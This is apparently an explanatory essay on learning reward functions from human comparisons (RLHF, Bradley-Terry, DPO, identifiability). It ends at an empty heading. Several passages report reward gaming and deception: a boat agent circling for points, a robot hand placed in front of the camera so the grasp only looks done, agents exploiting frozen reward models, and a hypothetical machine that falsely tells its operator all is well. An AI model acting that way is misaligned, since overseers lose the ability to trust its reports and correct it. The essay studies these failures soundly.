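# Learning a Reward Function from Preferences, and What Simulated Labellers Leave Out

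## How does an agent learn a reward function from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning gives a machine a goal without anyone having to write the goal down. A person compares pairs of examples of the machine's behaviour and marks the better one in each, a program fits a scoring rule to those marks, and the machine trains to score well. Much of the early work used simulated robots and video games. Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, it made the success of ChatGPT possible.

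Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent*, such as a robot's control program or a program that plays a video game, receives an observation at each step and responds with an action. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose the action, and in modern work this is nearly always a neural network. A *reward function* gives a number to each step of behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to make the total large. Usually a programmer writes the reward function beforehand, for example by giving points for shooting an enemy ship and subtracting points for being shot. When nobody knows quite what to write, a *reward model* can take its place. This is a function, usually a second neural network, that a program fits to comparisons and the agent then uses as its reward.

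### The training loop

The standard form of the method is an iterative procedure from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper's motivating examples were robots that clean a table or scramble an egg, but its experiments used more modest tasks, eight in simulated robotics and seven Atari games.

1. The policy acts in its environment, and the program records what the agent observes and does.
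2. The program cuts short stretches of behaviour, or *clips*, from the recording and picks pairs of them. (The papers call a clip a segment.)
3. A *labeller* looks at each pair and supplies a *comparison*: this clip is better, that one is better, or they are equal.
4. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons it has collected.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

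In practice the steps overlap. The policy trains while labels are still coming in, so the reward it is trained to maximise keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's parameters directly towards higher reward and had already succeeded on problems with changing rewards.

The labeller can be a person. Christiano and colleagues, for example, hired contractors and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The labeller can also be a *simulated oracle*, a program that picks whichever clip has the larger total *ground-truth reward*. This is a programmed reward function, such as a game score, that the experimenters treat as the correct goal. Or the labeller can be a trained model, usually a language model. Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that many teams now use such models because collecting human labels is slow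 and expensive.

Fitting a reward model takes far less human labelling than asking a person for every reward. An Atari agent in these experiments trained for 50 million steps, while its human labellers compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each clip 25 steps (1.7 seconds) long. The labellers therefore saw at most 275,000 steps, about half of one per cent of the agent's training, and the reward model had to generalise from these to predict rewards for the rest. For the robots, 700 human comparisons were enough to train on, and each took a person three to five seconds.

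Christiano and colleagues also tried to keep the goal from leaking into training by another route. According to the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they covered the score display in the Atari games, since a network could learn to read it. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agent, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

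The labeller has to keep comparing clips as the policy improves. The early clips come from a policy that acts at random and contain hardly any good play, so a reward model fitted only to them has little basis for scoring later behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the start, using oracle labels. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. Comparisons can become less frequent during training, however. In the Atari runs, 500 comparisons came from the untrained policy, and the rate then fell as training went on.

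Clip length is a compromise. People need time to work out what they are looking at, so shortening a clip below a second or two saves them almost no time. Longer clips carried more information per clip but less per frame. When the researchers used single frames instead of clips in the robot tasks, the agents did much worse with the same number of labels. But people find it hard to judge very long clips reliably, an observation that motivates *PAWS* (2026), a recent method that also uses short clips of fixed length.

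### From a verdict to a number

A comparison is a verdict on a whole clip, while the agent needs a number at every step. A sum connects the two. Add up the reward model's numbers over all the steps in clip A and call the total R(A). This total is the clip's *partial return*. Do the same for clip B. The probability that the labeller prefers A is then, by assumption,

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

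The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the sums are the same and approaches 1 as R(A) increases relative to the other sum. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of scoring items from paired comparisons. Here it turns the difference between two clips' predicted rewards into the chance that the labeller prefers one to the other. The closely related Elo system in chess uses the difference between two players' ratings to give the chance that one beats the other.

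Suppose the reward model gives the three steps in clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the three steps in clip B rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The rewards sum to 2 for A and 1 for B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the labeller picks A.

Once the labeller has chosen, the program scores the prediction with the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeller picked A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the total loss over the stored comparisons small. A comparison pushes harder on the difference between the two reward sums when its label is more surprising. The push is proportional to 0.27 when the label agrees with the prediction and to 0.73 when it does not.

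A single comparison doesn't show which step of clip A deserves credit for the preference. The network can learn this, to the extent that it does, only from many comparisons in which similar steps appear alongside different ones.

Ties fit into the same scheme. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for these methods, writes a label as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the labeller prefers the first clip, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if the clips are equally good. The loss weights the two logarithms by those numbers. In the example, a tie would give a loss of half of 0.31 plus half of 1.31, or 0.81. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two sums are equal, so training on a tie moves the sums closer together.

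The program keeps ties but discards pairs that the labeller cannot judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* illustrates the difference in its instructions to contractors for a task in which the agent has to balance a pendulum. Two clips in which the pendulum has already fallen are a tie, but if the pendulum is off the side of the screen, the contractor should normally click "can't tell".

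Christiano and colleagues corrected the formula to allow for accidental errors. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips widens, but people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This barely changes the prediction in the example, which becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71, but it has a large effect when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the labeller picks the worse clip, the plain formula gives a loss of about 10, and the fit will change a lot to accommodate what was probably a slip. With the correction, no probability falls below 0.05, so the loss cannot exceed 3.

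The model depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the probabilities for clips of equal length. Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before giving it to the agent. The model also assumes that people choose between clips by adding up reward, with some noise. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

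### Which pairs to ask about

Because human answers cost money, Christiano and colleagues tried to choose informative comparisons. They trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the agent's reward. Disagreement among the three models gave a rough measure of how uncertain the learned reward still was. The program drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it would send to the labeller, had each model predict the labeller's answers, and sent the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

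Suppose the three models predict that the labeller will prefer clip A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At least one model is wrong, and the labeller's answer will help to show which. If the predictions are 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, the average is the same, but all three models rate the clips as about equally good, so the answer will probably do little to improve them.

Choosing pairs by disagreement may not help. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that on a simulated four-legged robot, choosing by disagreement, or by the uncertainty of a single model, beat random choice, even though it produced more ties. Choosing pairs for their variety brought no gain. *B-Pref* ran these tests with simulated labellers, which do not get tired of pairs that are hard to judge. *UBP2*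 (2026) still lists disagreement sampling among the existing strategies for reducing the number of labels needed.

A more principled rule is to ask the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Christiano and colleagues had named this as the ideal but left it to others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) apply such a rule to a robot arm that has first watched a person demonstrate the task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee may steer it carefully around the laptop but ignore how close it comes to a bystander. Their program detects which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered badly and discards whatever it had inferred about them. Uncertainty is then concentrated in those aspects, so the rule selects questions about them. In simulation, this starting point beat the usual one by up to 30.8% when the robot could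 ask only a few questions. The paper still models the person's answers with Bradley-Terry, but adds weights for the aspects the person is attending to.

### Answers instead of clips

For a language model, a complete answer to a prompt takes the place of the clip. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer and returns a single number, so no summing is needed. The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their numbers. The loss is the same as before.

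*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the method that others copied. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers first trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so ranking collects labels quickly, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

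The language model, which is the policy here, was then trained to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for diverging from the model produced by the imitation stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in the comparisons it was trained on.

It is possible to leave out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), begin from a known result about training with such a penalty. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, r(y) for the answer's reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. For any one prompt, the best possible policy is

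π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Turned round, this expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers because they share a prompt, so it cancels. The resulting loss depends only on the policy and the comparisons. If β is 0.1, and training has made the better answer ten times as likely as it was and the worse answer a tenth as likely, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × (log 10 + log 10) = 0.46. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the better answer is then 0.61. Training proceeds as it would for a reward model, except that it adjusts the policy's parameters.

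DPO is attractive because it is much simpler to implement and trains more steadily, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Similar methods exist outside language models. The algorithm in *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between clips to estimate the difference in their returns, then updates the policy from those estimates without a reward model. DPO still assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Its loss is the reward-learning loss with the policy's log-probabilities in place of the reward, so if labellers choose differently, the error is trained directly into the policy.

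## Why use comparisons to specify what an agent should pursue?

Comparisons are useful when a goal is hard to write down as a reward function. Anyone who can write the reward down, as the designers of an Atari game did, may as well use it directly instead of fitting one to comparisons. Taylor (2016) uses the term *value specification*, which comes from Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, for research that makes it easier to state an intended goal as an objective function. Its counterpart is *error tolerance*, research on systems that avoid serious side effects even when their objective is slightly wrong. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes defining the behaviour we want from computing it. A definition still counts as one even if it requires infinite computing power or endless questions to a person.

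The argument for using comparisons, pieced together from the papers that propose it, goes roughly like this:

1. Many goals that people care about are hard to write as a reward function.
2. An agent that trains on a simplified version of the goal tends to exploit the simplification.
3. Demonstrations fail when nobody can perform the task, and they tend to hold the agent near the demonstrator's level when somebody can.
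4. People can often recognise the better of two attempts at a task they can neither define nor perform.
5. They compare more consistently than they give scores.
6. A reward model can stretch a small number of judgments over a long training run.
7. So comparisons can specify goals that nobody could write down or demonstrate.

### Writing the reward by hand

Most work, unlike a game, does not come with a score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of answering emails and running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done.

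A programmer can try to approximate those intentions. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes four ways this goes wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. A reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and it is hard to do both well. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment task, seem to deserve an infinite penalty, but standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. And if a task has several aims, the designer has to decide how to trade them off, often without knowing what the right balance is.

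The boat-racing game Coast Runners is the best-known example of how a reward meant to guide an agent can produce the wrong behaviour. The agent was supposed to finish the race quickly, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) explains that this extra reward changed the best policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had already described the case.

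Patching the reward whenever this happens leaves the machine maximising the wrong quantity. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) illustrates this with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later gave up. Hibbard suggested training a program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building a machine that produces as much recognised happiness as possible. The highest score would come from vast numbers of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. The objective counts happy-looking things regardless of their size or moral worth, so a powerful optimiser pushes the count up and lets everything else go to extremes. If the designer bans animatronics, the machine moves to the next-best option, such as drugging people.

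Besides Hibbard's hypothetical machine, Soares gives a real example, in which engineers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a solution nobody had thought to rule out.

None of this is a problem for goals that people can write exactly, such as winning at Go.

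### Showing the agent what to do

An alternative to comparisons is to demonstrate the task. In *imitation learning*, the policy copies the demonstrator, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Both need someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues note that people find it hard to control robots with many joints and bodies unlike ours.

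Demonstrators also overlook things, like the bystander in the coffee-cup example. Merker and colleagues note that the usual remedy, asking for another demonstration, puts the burden back on a person who has already struggled to convey what matters. Acting can also be an inefficient way to express a preference. Leike and colleagues observe that asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it yourself at eight for several days so that a machine can infer the preference.

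Imitation also limits performance, because a perfect imitator does only as well as the person it imitates. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether comparisons could help an agent exceed that limit. They pretrained agents on an expert's play in nine Atari games, then trained them further on a reward model fitted to comparisons. The combination beat imitation alone in seven games, and in Pong and Enduro the agents became better than humans. But a simulated oracle supplied most of the comparisons, so the experiment shows that comparisons can carry information that the demonstrations lack, not that people will supply it.

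Research on text summaries provides better evidence about people. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that labellers preferred summaries from models trained on human comparisons to the human-written summaries in the dataset. They also preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation. Length explained some of this preference. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, the models moved towards the maximum length allowed, and the preference for their summaries shrank once the researchers controlled for length.

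Demonstrations still have an advantage when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress from comparisons alone, because a labeller can't reward progress that never appears in a clip. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. I would therefore treat the two as complements.

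### Judging instead of doing

A person who can't write a good poem, or say what makes one good, may still know which of two poems is better. *GPT-2 preference learning*, an account of applying the method to poetry, recommends training a network to imitate critics rather than experts. Christiano and colleagues likewise wanted a method that works for tasks in which people can only recognise the desired behaviour, and that non-experts can use without giving much feedback.

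Leike and colleagues state the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They support it with an analogy from computer science. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show which human tasks satisfy it. As an exception, they note that judging a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, though an accompanying explanation makes it easier. Other outcomes, such as a long stretch of machine code, are too technical for an unaided person to judge.

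People are often said to compare more consistently than they score, but the evidence for this is limited. Christiano and colleagues gave it as their main reason for using comparisons, but it was something they had noticed in practice, and they measured a different advantage. They had an oracle supply either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip, and fitted a reward model to each kind of label. On the robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the totals hard to predict. In the Atari games neither kind of label was consistently better. Wirth and colleagues note that a numerical rating contains more information than a comparison, but say it is unclear whether people can convey the extra information reliably.

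### The backflip

Most experiments with the method use tasks that already have a programmed reward, so they can show only that comparisons recover a goal somebody has written. The argument for using comparisons to specify goals relies on three behaviours that Christiano and colleagues taught without a programmed reward.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to keep level with other cars. It stayed almost exactly even with them for much of the time, but changes in the background confused it. Enduro's own score rewards overtaking, so the goal of keeping level must have come from the labels.

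The backflip also shows how a reward model lets a small amount of human judgment guide much more training. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, while the labeller worked for less than an hour.

This is good but limited evidence that the method can work without a programmed reward. The researchers did the labelling themselves, so the results don't show that an outsider could have taught the same behaviours. They also judged success by watching videos, because without a programmed reward there was no score to report.

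It is also doubtful that nobody could write a reward function for the backflip. The longer version of the paper says it is unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for these behaviours, but in a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI gives a reward function for the backflip that took two hours to write. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height, its backward speed and how strongly its joints drive the movement. The resulting robot does flip, but OpenAI calls it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. In this case, an hour of judging gave a better result than two hours of programming. Summaries and poems are more convincing examples of goals that people can express through comparisons but can't write as a reward function.

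### From robot tricks to an alignment programme

Researchers had been learning from preferences for years before Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour in small tasks. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used short clips in 2012, but generated the answers from their own mathematical model and never tested the method on a person. Fürnkranz (2012) set out a formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and tried it with preferences computed from the measured utility of each run. Simulated labellers are therefore about as old as the field. Christiano and colleagues added scale, collecting roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort, and training deep networks on much harder tasks.

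More philosophical work was approaching the same idea through the question of how a very capable machine could acquire acceptable goals. Soares drew an analogy with image recognition. Nobody can write down a formal test for whether a video contains a cat, but programmers can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Perhaps a machine could learn to rate outcomes in the same way. Most of Soares's paper is about what might go wrong. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines one danger in detail. An agent that is still learning its values already has some, and these may give it a reason to manipulate what it learns next.

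In 2018, Leike and colleagues brought the two lines of work together by proposing that learning rewards, which they called *reward modelling*, could be a general way to build agents that act as their users intend. This approach rests on the assumption about evaluation and on one more, that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough. A reward model learns what the agent should achieve, and a separate policy learns how to achieve it. Developers can then inspect the goal separately from the behaviour, or switch to a better learning algorithm without teaching the goal again. The user also doesn't have to work out which of the agent's actions led to a good result.

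Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct reward function would deal with every problem that comes from a badly specified goal, including harmful side effects and resistance to being switched off. They give a short proof that such a function exists. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history of behaviour is one that avoids these problems. If at least one such history is possible, an agent that maximises this reward will behave well. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't show whether a network could learn the function from a practical amount of feedback.

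For outcomes that people can't judge alone, the paper proposes *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate harder ones. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel might use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. The paper leaves open whether mistakes would build up from one level to the next.

Leike and colleagues stress that this research direction may fail. They recommend starting with a benchmark that has a programmed reward, hiding that reward from the algorithm, and using it to generate artificial feedback. The programme was meant for goals that nobody can write down, but its first experiments therefore used tasks whose goals had already been programmed.

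### Goals written in prose

Developers can also describe a goal in ordinary language, and language model developers now write long documents about how their models should behave. Prose can cover situations that no labeller has seen, and other people can read it and object. But someone or something has to interpret it. The two methods also overlap, since the contractors in the 2017 experiments made their comparisons using a sentence or two of written instructions.

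A model trained on comparisons can learn behaviour the researchers don't want if their instructions to labellers are incomplete. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers asked labellers of summaries only to ensure accuracy. The labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original text, and after 60,000 labels the model had learned to copy. This matched the labellers' preferences but not the researchers'.

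Comparisons are now used alongside other signals. When a program can check a language model's output, for example by running tests on its code, developers can use that check as the reward. Learned preferences matter most for qualities that such checks don't capture. Robotics researchers still use the 2017 loop, but with a different labeller. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, ranks pairs or larger groups of scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task.

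### Does comparing amount to specifying?

Even if all six premises are true, it doesn't follow that the fitted reward matches what people want. The premises are about judgments of particular clips, but the reward function will be used to score behaviour nobody has judged.

One difficulty is that people judge what they can see. Soares imagines an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. A machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well and use the resources it saved to improve the operator's life. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second course. OpenAI saw a simple version when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object only appeared to do so, by placing its hand between the object and the camera.

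The examples may also leave out a distinction that people consider too obvious to mention. If a training set contains happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the rule "human-shaped things that look happy are good" fits it perfectly. Soares doubts that anyone would think to include a happy-looking animatronic with a low rating. Hibbard's problem then recurs in the goal the machine learns.

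*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble from any imperfect reward. A pair of reward functions is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other. When the agent may choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair is hackable unless one function is constant or the two rank all policies identically. Non-trivial exceptions exist if the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies. The result holds whether a person wrote the reward or a network learned it, so premise 2 applies to reward models as well.

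Human preferences may also be the wrong target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside whose preferences an agent should follow. Comparisons might convey what a labeller wants without showing that an agent should pursue it. All of this assumes that the labeller has settled preferences and that enough comparisons would identify them.

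Defenders of the method reply that people can keep giving comparisons throughout training, rather than specifying the goal once at the start. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) emphasises that a person can spot and correct bad behaviour as training goes on. If the agent finds a loophole, the labeller sees the result in later clips and judges it worse. The labeller doesn't have to foresee the loophole, which is what people who write a reward function by hand fail to do.

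Ibarz and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. They froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit the frozen models, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. When feedback continued throughout training, they saw temporary drops in performance but no persistent exploitation.

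This kind of correction is a real advantage over a fixed reward, though the labels again came mostly from an oracle. An exploit that lowers the game score can't fool an oracle, but a person might miss it. The agent also has to misbehave before anyone can mark it down. That is harmless in an Atari game, but Leike and colleagues give examples where it would do serious harm, such as an assistant sending an email it should never send or a robot injuring someone nearby. In those cases the reward model has to be right about behaviour that no labeller has yet seen.

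## Would unlimited comparisons determine the right reward?

A reward model can be wrong because the learner had too few comparisons to fit it to. Theorists set that problem aside by imagining a labeller who sees everything, has settled preferences, chooses exactly as the learner's formula predicts and answers as many comparisons as the learner needs. Anything the learner still can't work out is due to the limits of comparisons themselves. Unlimited answers from such a labeller determine the best behaviour in some settings but not in others. The result can depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether the labeller makes mistakes and whether every episode lasts the same number of steps.

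*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines when a preference model is *identifiable*. A *preference model*, such as the Bradley-Terry formula applied to partial returns, turns a reward function into the probabilities of a labeller's choices. Suppose a labeller who follows the model compares every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely many times each, and the learner then adopts any reward function that fits the answers as well as possible. The model is identifiable if, for every environment and clip length, the learned reward function is certain to have the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the two assign different numbers. An optimal policy is one that earns the largest total reward on average.

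### Which mistakes matter?

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test of whether a kind of data, such as comparisons or demonstrations, is good enough for a particular use of the reward function, such as computing an optimal policy. Some changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same, so no learner can detect them from the data. The data are good enough if every one of those changes would also leave the result of the use the same.

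Doubling every reward, for example, is harmless when the goal is to find an optimal policy, because the same policies stay optimal. But it matters in the usual training of language models, because it halves the relative weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Imagine paying a hiker a bonus for every metre climbed and charging the same amount for every metre descended. All routes from the car park to the summit earn the same bonus, so the scheme can't alter which route is best. In general, give each state s a number Φ(s), and add

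γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every step from s to s′. Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, apart from the number for the starting state, so the optimal policies stay the same. This holds in every environment.

Finally, the learner can assign any reward to steps that never happen. This is harmless unless those steps start to happen.

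### Noisy comparisons

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference in partial return into a choice probability, and the learner can run it backwards:

R(A) − R(B) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the labeller picks A. If the labeller picks A 73% of the time, its partial return must be higher by 1. Unlimited repetitions of the same question reveal p exactly, so the learner can find the difference between any two clips. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a theorem of Skalse and colleagues for whole episodes of a fixed length. The comparisons determine every episode's total reward up to one constant that all the episodes share, and this is enough to determine the optimal policy.

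Unlimited comparisons of whole episodes would not determine the reward for each step, because they can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or only in steps the agent can't reach. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of clips determine the reward for every possible step exactly if the clips can start anywhere and have any length. But the proof allows some odd comparisons, such as one between a single step and an empty clip in which nothing happens, which fixes the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues' labellers never made such a comparison, because their clips were of equal length.

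Demonstrations reveal less about the reward than comparisons do. An optimal demonstrator shows only which actions are best. A demonstrator who makes errors in a known way reveals more about the sizes of the rewards, but the demonstrations still can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to environments with continuous states and actions.

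### Comparisons without errors

A perfectly consistent labeller always picks the clip with the larger partial return, as a simulated oracle does. Knox and colleagues show that a learner trained on such a labeller's choices may have no way to find the best policy.

In their example, an agent chooses once between a safe option with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of 11 and −10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the reward for winning were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should play safe. The labeller sees only three possible clips: the agent won, lost or played safe. The labeller prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the reward for winning is 11, 9 or any other number above zero. The learner therefore can't determine whether to gamble, however many comparisons it collects.

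The problem can also arise when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building by the window, which takes one step and has a reward of −10, or by the stairs, which takes two steps. If each step on the stairs has a reward of −4, the stairs are better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the window is better. A labeller who sees one-step clips prefers a step on the stairs to the jump in both cases, so these comparisons don't determine which route is better. Longer clips would settle this example, but Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar one for any fixed clip length.

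Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons of clips never determine the scale of the reward, but in some environments they determine everything else. This is possible because a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. For example, if an agent can collect coins and gems, a labeller who compares five coins with one gem reveals whether a gem is worth more than five coins. In other environments, the labels reveal only which steps have higher rewards than others and which have a reward of zero.

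A learner could solve the gambling problem by asking about the gamble itself, which is a *lottery*, meaning a set of outcomes with known probabilities. If a labeller chooses between an even chance of winning or losing and the certainty of playing safe, the choice shows whether the prize is above or below 10. Varying the odds reveals the prize exactly. The labeller is indifferent when the chance of winning is 10/21 (about 48%) if the prize is 11, or 10/19 (about 53%) if the prize is 9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same idea in the 1940s to put numbers on preferences, and it doesn't require the labeller to make any errors.

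The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results, which take the discount factor as known.

| What the learner receives | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | The scale, and sometimes everything except the order of the step rewards and which are zero | Not always |
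| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over whole episodes | The scale; potential shaping; rewards for unreachable steps | Yes |

### What errors reveal

A labeller who makes mistakes can be more useful than one who never does. Suppose one pair of clips has partial returns of 10 and 11, and another has 10 and 100. A perfect oracle always picks the clip with the higher return, so its labels don't distinguish the two gaps. A Bradley-Terry labeller picks the better clip 73% of the time in the first pair and almost always in the second, so we can use its error rate to estimate the size of the gap.

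Collecting that information can take a very large number of labels. With a prize of 11, a Bradley-Terry labeller prefers playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons. With a prize of 9, it does so about once in 8,000. A learner would need tens of thousands of answers to the same question to tell the two prizes apart. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the labeller would prefer playing safe 25% of the time with the larger prize and 29% with the smaller one, and a few thousand answers would be enough.

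Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this into a general condition. They prove that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy if it knows the curve that links differences in reward to choice probabilities and the curve is never too flat. The flatter the curve, the more comparisons their method needs. A perfectly consistent labeller's curve is flat everywhere except for a jump at zero, and they prove that the optimal policy can then be impossible to determine. The optimal policy can also be impossible to determine if the learner doesn't know which of two curves the labeller follows.

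Something similar is true of demonstrations. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their rewards from their behaviour. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake, which reveals the preference. For most of the biases they tried, the program made better inferences from people with some degree of bias than from perfectly rational people, provided it had the right model of the bias. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour.

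Errors also give no information about scale unless the learner knows how reliable the labeller is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that when several labellers have unknown reliability, only the product of reliability and reward difference affects their answers. A careful labeller who sees small differences gives the same answers as a careless one who sees large differences. This ambiguity doesn't change which policy is optimal. But if reliability can be negative, as it is for someone who tends to pick the worse clip, reversing the signs of the reward and every labeller's reliability also leaves the answers unchanged, so the learner has to assume that at least one labeller is trying to help.

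### The same problem in language models

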